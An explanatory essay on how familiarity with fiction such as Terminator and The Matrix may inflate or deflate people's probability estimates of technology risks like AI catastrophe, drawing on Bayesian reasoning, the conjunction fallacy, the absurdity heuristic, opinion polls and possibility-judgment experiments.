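# How fictional familiarity distorts probability judgments about emerging technology risks

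## Judging the chance of something that has not yet happened

When someone brings up the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), the listener often asks, "like *Terminator*?" In the *Terminator* series, which began in 1984, a military computer system named Skynet becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war to wipe out humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, recalls in Read the Sequences' *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* that this was the first reply he heard more than half the time, and that the usual alternatives were *The Matrix* and Isaac Asimov's robots. Other technologies also have stock films, such as *Jurassic Park* for genetic engineering.

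Fictional familiarity means knowing about a possible event mainly from fiction, whether by reading or watching the stories or by picking them up from jokes, images and conversation. The question is whether this familiarity changes how likely people think the event is, and in which direction.

Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but nobody can do this for a disaster caused by a technology that has only just arrived. The political scientist Daniel Drezner points out in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* that history has few examples of world-ending threats, particularly from new technology rather than plague. Experts and ordinary citizens therefore draw on fictional ones.

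The lack of any past catastrophe is also hard to interpret. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, suggests that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction because humanity has never experienced one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), gives a statistical reason for caution. Even if life dies out early on most planets like Earth, anyone able to ask about it must live on a planet where life survived. That person would see a long history of survival whether the danger was great or small, so this history is much weaker evidence of safety than the record of a street where no house has ever burned.

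### Credence, base rate, reference class and calibration

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, from 0 to 100%. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gave a credence of more than 10% that AI will cause human extinction within a decade, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. Credences on this subject differ widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99% for an AI-caused catastrophe with the view of Yann LeCun, another prominent researcher, that the probability is effectively zero.

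A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened among comparable cases. Diseases kill about 16 times as many people as accidents, so among deaths from either cause the base rate of disease is 16 in 17, or about 94%. In a study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues that Yudkowsky describes, people who judged this intuitively thought the two causes killed equally often.

The reference class is the set of past cases from which the base rate comes. To forecast how a 20-year-old is likely to die, an actuary would look at deaths among the young, where accidents account for a far larger share. For an emerging technology, the choice of class can largely determine the answer. Someone who compares advanced AI with earlier inventions finds no case of human extinction, while someone who compares it with the arrival of a more capable species among less capable ones finds many extinctions. It is not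 obvious which class is better, and a person with no class in mind may use a film as if it were a past case, an error Yudkowsky calls generalization from fictional evidence.

Calibration is how well a person's confidence matches what happens. About 70% of the claims to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance come true. People who feel very sure tend to be poorly calibrated. Yudkowsky cites a 1977 experiment in which Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people which of two causes of death was more frequent, and what odds they would give on being right. Up to odds of 3 to 1, the answers were right about as often as the odds implied. At 100 to 1, 73% of the answers were right, compared with the 99% implied by the odds.

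Testing a forecaster's accuracy requires many forecasts with known outcomes. Forecasts of human extinction can't be tested this way, because extinction can happen at most once and no one would be alive afterward to check the forecast. Researchers can still test the same forecaster on smaller questions, which gives some idea of how much to trust their forecast of extinction.

### Changing a credence and scoring it

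Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should move a credence. It is simplest in odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A credence of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new type of chemical plant has a dangerous design flaw, which is odds of 1 to 9. A stress test then goes badly, and a bad result is three times as likely with the flaw as without it. Multiplying her odds by this ratio of three gives 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25%.

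Suppose that, instead of running the test, she watches a thriller in which such a plant blows up. The studio would have made the film whether or not the flaw exists, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and her credence should stay near 10%. The ratio may not be exactly 1, because a screenwriter may have talked to people who know such plants. She would be treating the film like a failed stress test if she raised her credence to 25%, or like a passed one if she lowered it to 4% because she now associates exploding plants with fiction.

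The logarithmic score measures a forecast's accuracy by taking the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect score is 0, and lower scores are worse. The score heavily penalizes forecasters who nearly rule out something that then happens. With natural logarithms, a forecaster who gave an accident a 50% chance scores −0.69 if it occurs, while one who gave it 1% scores −4.61.

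### Inflation and deflation

A credence is inflated when it is higher than a person's real evidence supports, and deflated when it is lower. The inflation hypothesis is that a familiar story raises people's estimates of a danger because dangers that are easy to picture feel likely. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic. Two of the speakers covered in *Why They Disagree* (2025) apply the idea to AI. They think a century of robot-takeover fiction has taught people to see a takeover as the logical next step.

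In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) distinguish intrinsic causes of concern, meaning new evidence about a threat, from extrinsic causes, such as a film, which change how much people worry without adding evidence. They conjecture that ChatGPT's abilities justify some of the recent rise in concern about superintelligent AI, and that Skynet's hold on the imagination accounts for some of the rest. But they decline to estimate how probable a hostile superintelligence is. This weakens their argument, because nobody can show that people worry too much without some estimate of how much worry the evidence warrants. They also concede that extrinsic causes can do good. If people worry too little about climate change, a well-made film might bring their concern closer to the right level.

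According to the deflation hypothesis, the same familiarity lowers estimates because when a danger sounds like a film plot, people treat it as fiction. Stephen Hawking and three other scientists warned of this in The Independent in 2014, when the AI thriller *Transcendence* was in cinemas, writing that it was tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as "mere science fiction". The absurdity heuristic, which means treating a claim as improbable because it does not look like normal experience, would also lower estimates.

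Bostrom had already described a "good-story bias" that can distort risk estimates in either direction. If people take their sense of what is realistic from films and novels, he writes, they will overrate dangers that make good plots, such as an invasion by robot warriors that human heroes repel, and dismiss dangers that make poor ones, such as a sudden extinction with no warning and no successors. He proposes correcting for this by shifting credence from the dramatic scenarios to the dull ones, which might raise the estimated total for all existential risks. In his account, people underrate dangers that films don't depict, whereas Hawking and his co-authors feared that people would underrate a danger that several films do depict.

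Both hypotheses can be true of different people. Someone who knows nothing about AI except *Terminator* may find a takeover easy to imagine and raise the estimate, while a computer scientist who is tired of hearing about the film may lower hers. Both can also be true of different features of one risk. A viewer might overestimate the chance of armed robots marching through ruins and underestimate the chance of software doing damage through ordinary computer networks. The columnist Steven Greenhut expresses both alarm and dismissal in R Street Institute's *Terminators aren’t coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026). He admits that dystopian films make it easy to think about building a bunker, and he likens a report on AI systems slipping out of control to the scene before Skynet becomes self-aware, yet the headline is dismissive. The column cannot show what probability he would have given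 had he never seen the film.

A film can change viewers' estimates of a risk without changing the average estimate. If half the audience moves from 10% to 15% and the other half from 10% to 5%, the mean is still 10%, and a researcher who looks only at the mean will find no effect.

Some writers doubt that comparing AI to *Terminator* distorts judgment. Matthew Yglesias argues in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* that the films are a good introduction to AI risk, because the difficulty of keeping an AI system doing what its makers intend plays a major role in them. If he is right, a viewer who thinks that problem through and then raises her estimate of the risk has responded to an argument. Only the part of the increase that the argument does not support would count as inflation.

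### Probability, worry, attitude and support for regulation

Studies of public opinion on risky technologies measure several things that readers easily confuse: how likely people think an event is (probability), how much it troubles them (worry), whether they think the technology is good or bad on the whole (attitude), and what they want governments to do (support for regulation). Two American polls from September 2026 together covered all four. The news site Politico commissioned one, of 2,064 adults, reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The other is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

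| Quantity | Question, in paraphrase | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | How great is the risk that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate | The Express Tribune |
| Worry | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Attitude | Will AI do more harm or more good in your daily life? | 53% harm, 34% good | Quinnipiac University Poll |
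| Support for regulation | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose | Quinnipiac University Poll |

Politico's respondents rated the size of a risk, but the headlines of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported those ratings as fear. The question is also a rough measure of probability. "Moderate" may mean 5% to one person and 40% to another, and some respondents will have considered how bad the event would be as well as how likely it is.

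People can think a disaster is likely without treating it as urgent. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters for The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% called extinction from AI likely, while 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. The title's "don't care" overstates this, since a voter can be frightened of AI and still put two other issues first. Worry is also limited. Agar and Vilaça borrow the psychologist Elke Weber's idea of a "finite pool of worry", in which a new fear crowds out an old one. Probability estimates for separate dangers don't compete in this way, so a person can raise her estimates for a pandemic and an AI disaster at the same time.

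Politics also affects worry. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. Both groups had access to the same films, so the films alone are a poor explanation for the divergence.

Some survey questions labelled as measures of risk actually measure attitude. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the label "AI risk" to a 1-to-7 rating of whether AI is an opportunity or a risk to human society. A person who gives catastrophe a 5% chance and expects great medical advances might well answer near the "opportunity" end. A high risk rating also does not imply opposition. In the nine countries covered by *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military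 use, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The researchers suggest that some of these people worry about AI because they think it is powerful.

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) links support for regulation and fear of uncontrollable AI to different beliefs. Support depended mainly on what people thought of the existing rules. Of those who thought the rules were not strict enough, 93.4% wanted legal requirements for AI, compared with 72.9% of those who thought them too strict. Fear of uncontrollable AI was most strongly associated with the belief that AI spreads misinformation. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports little strong evidence that well-publicized extinction warnings had increased public interest in regulating AI.

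A study can avoid much of this confusion by asking the same people separate questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) did this with the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard University. The median probability rose from 50% to 70%, confidence rose too, and afterwards 96% of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority. The probability question was about advanced AI "developed unimpeded", so the 70% is not comparable with Hubinger's figure, which has no such condition. The audience also heard arguments during the event, so how much of the 20-point rise was inflation depends on how good those arguments were.

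## The argument that people treat stories as evidence

Yudkowsky first spoke of "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk, according to the discussion forum LessWrong, and he set out the argument in full in a 2007 essay. He claims that a film can shape people's probability estimates even when they know it is invented. To show that viewers knew the *Terminator* films were fiction, he remarks in Read the Sequences that they did not spend August 29, 1997, the day nuclear war begins in the series, in fallout shelters. Parts of his argument are logic or arithmetic and hold regardless of how viewers behave, but only experiments can settle its psychological claims.

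### Authors choose events for drama

Novelists and screenwriters need events that hold an audience, so the disasters they invent are not a fair sample of those that could happen. Suppose a new technology could cause a catastrophe in 1,000 equally likely ways. In 100 of them people have time to fight back, and in the other 900 everyone dies before noticing a problem. If studios film half of the first group and 1% of the second, they will make 50 films about a struggle and nine about sudden death. Someone who judged by the films would conclude that about 85% of such catastrophes involve a struggle, when the true figure is 10%.

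Bostrom claims that people do judge this way, and calls the tendency good-story bias. A sudden extinction would be dull to watch, so few people have seen one on screen. It feels unfamiliar, and people mistake that unfamiliarity for improbability. *Consume fiction wisely*, an essay on LessWrong, applies the idea to an alien attack. Many people would expect a battle with heavy losses on both sides, as in the film *Independence Day*, although aliens able to cross interstellar space could simply throw a rock at the Earth at 1% of the speed of light.

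The argument is right that a sample chosen for drama will mislead anyone who takes it as representative, but its claim that people treat stories as evidence is a conjecture. Bostrom introduces it with "suppose", offers no experiment on films, and calls the data on how people misjudge risks ambiguous.

### A story has only one outcome

Yudkowsky argues that correcting for drama would not be enough, because even a novelist who cared only about realism would have to choose one future to describe. A forecaster can spread probability over several outcomes or admit to having no idea. To show why a novelist can't, Yudkowsky wrote a parody in which a man boards an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%.

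A reader objected that an author could decide each event by rolling dice. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this misses the point. An analyst who thinks the stock market has a 60% chance of rising must be able to report that probability. If she rolls a ten-sided die, gets a 7 and announces that the market will fall, her method picks outcomes at the right frequency, but her forecast leaves out what she knew about the other outcomes.

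This logical limit applies to each story individually. Someone who has read a hundred novels, each with a different future, has at least encountered a range of outcomes. One commenter on the essay suggested that people who read no science fiction are worse off, because they imagine the future as the present with jetpacks and silver jumpsuits. But reading many novels still doesn't show how likely each future is, since publishers also choose stories for entertainment.

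### Many details under one label

A film contains hundreds of assumptions, and people refer to all of them by its title. Yudkowsky thinks this makes the assumptions look like a single idea, which a listener then accepts or rejects whole. Another commenter compared using the title to compressing a file, because asking "have you seen *The Matrix*?" is much quicker than explaining a simulated world from scratch but introduces errors. The speaker and listener may also remember the film differently. Yglesias, who defends *Terminator* as an introduction to AI risk, concedes in Slow Boring that most people who saw it once, long ago, remember Arnold Schwarzenegger as a time-traveling android who gets into fights.

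Judging the bundle as one thing is risky because each added detail can only lower the probability of the whole. Take a thriller about an engineered virus. A laboratory makes the virus, a worker carries it out by accident, it spreads before anyone notices, the vaccine fails, and governments collapse. Let each of these five events be 80% likely, given the ones before it. The probability that all five happen is

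0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

Every step looks like a safe bet, yet the plot as a whole is twice as likely to be false as true.

People often fail to make this adjustment. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the name "conjunction fallacy" to the error of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), they described Linda, who is 31, outspoken and bright, studied philosophy, and as a student cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

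Their forecasting experiments are closer to the case of films. In April 1982 they asked 245 students about disasters in the following year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and the other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The average estimates (geometric means) were 2.2% for any flood and 3.1% for a flood caused by the earthquake. The 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul that July, most of them professional analysts, made the same error. One group put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983 at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a break at 0.47%, more than three times as high, although the combination was necessarily less likely.

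The invasion supplies a reason for the break, which turns the event into a small story. Tversky and Kahneman observe that people's intuitions favor outcomes that make good stories. The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, but a similar misreading can't explain the analysts' answers. As Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy*, each group of analysts saw only one of the two statements and had nothing to contrast it with.

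The multiplication is certain, and the experiments show that a plausible cause can raise estimates. How far this applies to fiction is less clear. The participants read one-sentence scenarios that weren't presented as entertainment. Tversky and Kahneman also designed their problems to provoke the error, and they warn that the results don't show how common it is elsewhere. Small changes in wording made a large difference. When they asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked for the number of men out of 100 instead, the share fell to 25%.

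### Too much credence in one plot, too little in the rest

Detail can also draw attention away from the other ways a disaster might happen. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who use scenarios to estimate probabilities will think an outcome that needs a chain of likely steps is more probable than an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways. If seven independent events each have a 90% chance, the chance that all of them happen is 48%. If seven independent accidents each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 52%. People tend to overestimate the first probability and underestimate the second.

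Yudkowsky argues that human extinction belongs with the seven accidents because any of several causes would be enough, including some nobody has thought of. A viewer could therefore overestimate the probability of the one plot she has seen and underestimate the probability of extinction as a whole. The same mistake can misdirect spending. Yudkowsky cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who complained that the American government was guarding particular targets against "movie-plot" terrorism at the expense of emergency services that could respond to any disaster.

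Reassuring stories have the same weakness. Someone might argue that a technology is safe because a treaty will limit it, inspectors will enforce the treaty, and defenses will stop any weapon that gets past them. If safety depends on five such conditions, each 80% likely given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is only about 33%. A film in which the heroes save the world also depends on many things going right, so a vivid plot can also lead people to underestimate danger.

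### The film as a historical case

The central psychological claim is that people use films as historical precedents, even when they don't think the films predict the future. When Yudkowsky asked people to suppose that someone builds a very intelligent machine, he noticed that they would reply, "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" To him, they sounded as if they were talking about a war that had happened on another planet or in a fourteenth-century Italian city-state, and asking whether history would repeat itself.

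He suggests two mechanisms. One combines availability with anchoring, which is the tendency of a starting point to pull later estimates toward it even when people know it is irrelevant. The other is the ordinary habit of forming categories. After seeing three zebras, people expect the fourth to resemble them. The Borg in *Star Trek* are cold, mechanical villains whose bodies are part machine. Someone who has seen three of them may similarly expect anyone with a computer connected to the brain to be cold and mechanical, even though the Borg are fictional.

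Both mechanisms are plausible, but Yudkowsky gives only weak support for applying them to films. A brief anchor can shift people's estimates, but it doesn't follow, as he argues, that a two-hour film should shift them much more. Films rarely supply a number, and audiences have years of practice at treating them as invented. The rest of his evidence comes from his own conversations and from press articles. A commenter fairly complained that his essay criticizes stories for lacking probabilities but doesn't estimate how often people commit the fallacy or how much it harms them. A person who mentions *Terminator* may be using it as a precedent or may only be checking what the conversation is about, and a listener can't tell which from the remark alone. Experiments on what readers learn from invented stories can separate these possibilities better than anecdotes can.

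### The film chooses the question

Films can also shape what people discuss. Yudkowsky says journalists asked him whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, two films about intelligent machines. He compares this to asking whether the government should cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich, since both questions leave out every other option. Someone who starts from *The Matrix* will picture robot armies and wonder which side would win, and is less likely to ask how many different kinds of AI people could build or how much depends on the choices they make at the start.

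Yudkowsky makes the point more precise by measuring evidence in bits. One bit of evidence doubles the odds on a claim, which is a likelihood ratio of 2. In *The Matrix*, machines keep people in capsules while their minds live in a simulated world. Yudkowsky treats that future as a 100-bit proposition, so specific that it would take 100 bits of evidence to bring it to even odds. Before any evidence, its odds are 1 to 2¹⁰⁰, about the chance of correctly calling 100 coin tosses in a row.

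| Bits of evidence | Odds on the claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2¹⁰⁰ | effectively zero |
| 90 | 1 to 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 98 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 100 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 105 | 32 to 1 | 97% |

After 98 bits of evidence, the claim has a 20% chance of being true and deserves serious discussion. Only seven more bits raise that to about 97%. Of the 105 bits needed for near-certainty, 98 go into singling out this possibility from all the others, before it makes sense to ask whether it is true.

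A person who gets the question from a film skips that work. She already has the capsules in mind, so she may feel that 20%, or even 5%, is a cautious place to start. If she then finds seven bits of good evidence, meaning evidence 128 times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false, she could go from 20% to 97%. Without the first 98 bits, the same evidence should leave her at odds of 1 to 2⁹³.

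The calculation follows from Bayes' rule, but the figure of 100 bits is only an illustration, since nobody has counted the assumptions in *The Matrix*. The number of bits also depends on how specific the question is. It takes far less evidence to justify asking whether AI systems could escape their makers' control, because that could happen in many ways. The argument is therefore strong against debating a film's plot and much weaker against debating the general danger the plot illustrates. Experiments are needed to show whether viewers really start from too high a credence. Some will consider the capsules briefly and answer "no". That answer is harmless unless they conclude that they have dealt with the danger of AI in general. Yudkowsky remarks that making people begin by refuting *Terminator* would be a good way to corrupt the debate.

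### What a story can contribute

An author's opinion about the future carries some weight if she has thought hard about it, but Yudkowsky describes a time when he treated the story itself as evidence. Someone told him that the novelist Vernor Vinge did not seem to expect brain-computer interfaces to increase intelligence much, and cited Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced time traveler in *Marooned in Realtime*, who doesn't seem especially powerful. Yudkowsky protested that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realized that he was using a fictional character's losses as evidence about real technology. He could properly say only that Vinge had chosen to write Tunç that way, for reasons that might or might not include what Vinge actually expected.

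A commenter later pointed out that Tunç's injuries are good evidence about what Vinge believes. Another, responding to the essay *Learning from counterfactuals*, said the general rule is not to mix up the "referents", the things a piece of evidence is about. A novel is direct evidence about its author, but it is evidence about the future only to the extent that the author wrote what she expected and had good grounds for expecting it. An interview or article by the same author would usually show both more clearly.

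A stronger defense is that fiction supplies hypotheses. The computer engineer Wei Dai argues in *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight* (2010) that a novel can provide insight even if it provides little evidence. One main form of insight, in his account, is a possibility that a person had never considered but should have given a non-negligible probability from the start. A perfect reasoner would not need such insight because it would already have considered every possibility, but people overlook some. Dai credits Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* with insights that greatly influenced his life.

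This is compatible with the argument about bits, because a novel can put a neglected possibility on the list, and the reader must then find out how much evidence there is for it. A commenter on Dai's essay thought even this gave fiction too much credit, because people would learn more by asking directly what could happen than by asking what would make an entertaining story. The commenter contrasted *Terminator* with the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that pursues the single goal of making paperclips at everyone's expense. Philosophers use the paperclip maximizer to isolate the consequences of one assumption, and it doesn't need a hero or a final battle. The commenter is probably right that asking directly is the better method, but most people never carry out such an analysis, and without the novel they might never come across the possibility.

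A bolder defense would be that storytellers understand how people behave, so a good plot can be treated as a forecast. Cautionary tales are a problem for this view because their writers describe a disaster in the hope that readers will prevent it. If readers do prevent it, the tale will look like a failed prediction.

Meeting a hypothesis in fiction need not make it seem more likely, as dragons show. In the discussion of *Consume fiction wisely*, one reader remarked that no adult thinks dragons more likely to be real after *Game of Thrones*. Another replied that nobody would have the idea of a dragon without fiction, so stories must have raised its probability enormously. Even if the second reader is right, most adults still give dragons a probability close to zero, because they know a good deal about animals. Few people know as much about AI or engineered viruses. If fiction does inflate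 people's probability estimates, the effect should be larger where the audience knows less about the subject, which researchers can test.

Yudkowsky's argument does not make resemblance to fiction a reason to disbelieve a claim. If someone fears AI only because of *Terminator*, her fear is not evidence about AI, so it should not change a listener's estimate of the danger in either direction. The film's complete plot is very improbable because it contains so many details, and it would be just as improbable if no one had filmed it. The broader claim that AI could cause a catastrophe does not share that improbability, since it would also be true in countless other futures. Listeners do not always separate the broader claim from the fictional plot. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay had given a talk on whether self-replicating killing machines might exist in interstellar space, an idea familiar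 from Fred Saberhagen's "berserker" novels. The commenter noticed that some of the audience did not take the question very seriously, though the same people might well worry about more ordinary threats to human survival.

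## The absurdity heuristic and the dismissal of strange-sounding risks

People who dismiss killing machines in interstellar space because the idea sounds like a novel are using the absurdity heuristic. Yudkowsky describes it as the mirror image of the representativeness heuristic, which is judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. In the Linda problem, for example, students thought Linda was probably a feminist because her description resembled a feminist's. With the absurdity heuristic, the less an event resembles ordinary experience, the less likely it seems. Yudkowsky's examples of events that seem absurd are an egg unscrambling itself, water flowing upward, the dead coming back to life and a machine thinking.

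The heuristic is often right, and nobody can do without it. *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends an earlier post that had mocked Neom, a Saudi plan for a skyscraper as long as Ireland. A reader had objected that finding something absurd is not an argument. The post replies that every argument ends in a premise its author thinks too obvious to prove. A calculation that Neom would cost ten times its budget assumes that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than anyone else. Research into Saudi building costs would assume that the Saudis aren't hiding a revolutionary construction technology. People have to stop checking their assumptions at some point, and it is hard to know when they have stopped too soon.

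### When the heuristic becomes a bias

Yudkowsky names three conditions under which the absurdity heuristic misleads. One is that a person knows laws that should override appearances. A rising balloon seems to violate the rule that things fall, but someone who can calculate the forces on it will find that a helium balloon must rise. Yudkowsky also cites the radio inventor Lee de Forest, whom prosecutors accused of fraud in 1913 for selling stock in his Radio Telephone Company. De Forest had said that the human voice could be transmitted across the Atlantic within a few years, and the prosecutors called such statements "absurd and deliberately misleading". Engineers made the first transatlantic voice transmission in 1915.

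The heuristic also misleads when people ignore abstract evidence because its conclusion sounds wrong. Yudkowsky's example is research that, in his reading, shows no net benefit from additional spending on medicine. Many people find this absurd because medicine cures disease. Yudkowsky calls their rejection of the research "absurdity bias" only if the feeling of absurdity causes it, and not if they reject the research because they found a flaw in it. An observer often cannot tell which has happened.

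The absurdity heuristic fails when surface patterns don't last through the forecast period, and this condition matters most for emerging technology. Yudkowsky thinks that over fifty years these patterns usually don't last. He believes deeper rules do, and says no event of the twentieth century broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists already knew in 1850. One reader objected that nuclear reactions do break the 1850 version, and that physicists saved the law by counting mass as a form of energy. Another asked which surface patterns are stable, and for how long. Yudkowsky doesn't answer this in his essay, so a forecaster who accepts his point still can't tell which strange predictions to take seriously.

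### Has it done worse than "I don't know"?

Yudkowsky also writes that the absurdity heuristic has done worse than "maximum entropy" over the last few centuries. Maximum entropy means spreading probability evenly over the possibilities, as someone with no information would.

A reader replied that the absurdities people remember are a selected sample. *Denying the possible* (Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on how children judge possibility, mentions flying machines, nuclear energy and radio signals that cross oceans. People confidently called each of these impossible and were proved wrong within their lifetimes. The review also mentions the alchemists who spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold, and the many inventors of perpetual motion machines. Histories of technology focus on the successes, and most of the absurd predictions that failed have left no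 trace.

The logarithmic score shows how often absurd-sounding claims would have to come true for Yudkowsky to be right. Suppose a forecaster gives every such claim a 1% chance, and 10% of them come true. She scores −4.61 on each claim that comes true and −0.01 on each that does not, so her average is

0.1 × (−4.61) + 0.9 × (−0.01) ≈ −0.47

A forecaster who gave each claim 10% would average −0.33, and one who always said 50%, the equivalent of "I don't know" on a yes-or-no question, would average −0.69. Saying 1% is therefore too confident, but it still scores better than saying 50% unless more than about 15% of the claims come true. That threshold falls as the forecast gets closer to zero.

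| Credence given to each absurd-sounding claim | Share that must come true before 50% scores better |
|---|---|
| 10% | 27% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.0001% | 5% |

A forecaster who says 0% gets an infinitely bad score the first time she is wrong. Doubting strange claims is therefore much safer than ruling them out. *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* recommends that people record their predictions and check them. If a third of the events to which they assigned a 1% chance happen, they are dismissing claims too early.

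Yudkowsky's claim looks better if we count questions instead of individual claims. Imagine 100 questions about the future, each with 20 possible answers, ten of which sound absurd. A forecaster who relies on the heuristic divides 1% among the ten absurd answers and 99% among the rest, while someone who knows nothing gives every answer 5%. The heuristic does worse than ignorance if the true answer sounds absurd in more than about 15 of the 100 questions. If this happens in 20 questions, the heuristic does worse even though only 20 of the 1,000 absurd answers, or 2%, have come true.

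Yudkowsky complains that the heuristic ruled out "the actual outcomes", which fits this second way of counting. But he gives no count of either kind, so his claim remains unproven. A fair test would need questions and answers written down in advance. Forecasters' underestimates of AI progress are suggestive, but they concern a single technology.

### Experiments on judging events impossible

Psychologists have studied a more extreme form of dismissal, in which people say an unusual event can't happen at all. In a 2007 experiment described by Goulding and colleagues, Andrew Shtulman and Susan Carey asked children and adults whether various events could happen in real life. Some events were ordinary, such as eating an apple, some were impossible, such as walking through a brick wall, and others were merely strange, such as drinking onion juice or growing a beard down to one's toes. Adults accepted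 the strange events about as readily as the ordinary ones. Children aged 4 to 6 mostly said the strange events could not happen, although they agreed with adults about the ordinary and impossible ones. Eight-year-olds accepted more strange events, but far fewer than adults.

Low probability alone does not explain these answers, because children generally understand that a person could draw the only red marble from a bag with ten blue ones without looking. They seem to be rejecting strangeness, as the absurdity heuristic would predict. They have not simply misunderstood the word "could" either. *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality* (Pabla, Shtulman and Friedman, 2025) found that children aged 4 to 7 also mostly denied that the strange events had ever happened. Much younger children do better when they see events for themselves. *Young children distinguish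 the impossible from the merely improbable* (Stahl and Feigenson, 2024) compared what 335 two- and three-year-olds learned after nearly identical improbable and impossible events, and concluded that children this age do tell the two apart.

Explaining how a strange event could happen does little to convince children that it is possible. Six- and seven-year-olds can suggest that someone might get a peacock from a pet store and still insist that nobody could have one. Hearing about a similar event works better. In *Children affirm the possibility of improbable events*, Goulding and Friedman told 120 children aged 4 to 6 either ordinary or improbable facts. Those who heard that someone owned a pet elephant, for example, were more likely to agree that a person could own a pet zebra.

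Adults may also rely on precedents. Most people think a person could live to 120 but not to 200. Few know any biology that would rule out 200, but they do know of people who lived to slightly over 100. Goulding and Friedman (2021), in *Possibility judgments may depend on assessments of similarity to known events*, tested the idea with 80 events, ranging from wearing a baseball cap to living for a thousand years. One group of American adults rated from 1 to 5 whether each event could ever happen in real life. Another group rated whether they had heard of it, or something similar, actually happening. The two groups' average ratings for the events had a correlation of 0.92, where the maximum is 1.

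Much of that agreement was inevitable, since nobody has heard of anything like an outright impossibility. For the 18 events that were neither clearly impossible nor clearly familiar, the correlation was 0.61. This figure is more informative, but it only compares group averages and doesn't show that remembering a precedent changed anyone's mind. The researchers excluded 183 of their 303 participants for failing checks, such as a test of whether they had understood the instructions. Including everyone gave a similar result, 0.57.

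Other findings make it doubtful that adults dismiss strange events by reflex. Goulding and colleagues report that when adults must answer quickly, they become more likely to call immoral acts impossible, but no more likely to call improbable events impossible. In studies with 240 children aged 5 to 8 and 550 adults, people of all ages chose "impossible" less often when they could choose "possible, but unlikely" instead. Some apparent dismissals may therefore be low probability estimates from people who had no way to answer "unlikely".

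None of these experiments shows what happens when the most similar event a person can remember comes from a film. Goulding and Friedman asked about real life, so a participant who could think only of *Terminator* should have given a robot uprising a low similarity rating. As the previous section described, a person who treats the film as a precedent will tend to raise her estimate of the risk's probability. But someone else who can remember only a film might take this as a sign that nothing like it happens.

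### How fiction could trigger dismissal

When researchers announced plans for a center at Cambridge University to study threats to human survival, including AI, newspapers illustrated the story with red-eyed robot heads, and one used the phrase "Terminator centre" in its headline. A post on Practical Ethics, a blog at the University of Oxford, uses the coverage to describe a "silliness heuristic", which is broader than the absurdity heuristic. People may find a message silly because it seems obviously false, but also because it has no practical use for them, taking it seriously would make them look foolish, or their community finds it unacceptable. A serious argument can also seem silly merely because it resembles a silly one.

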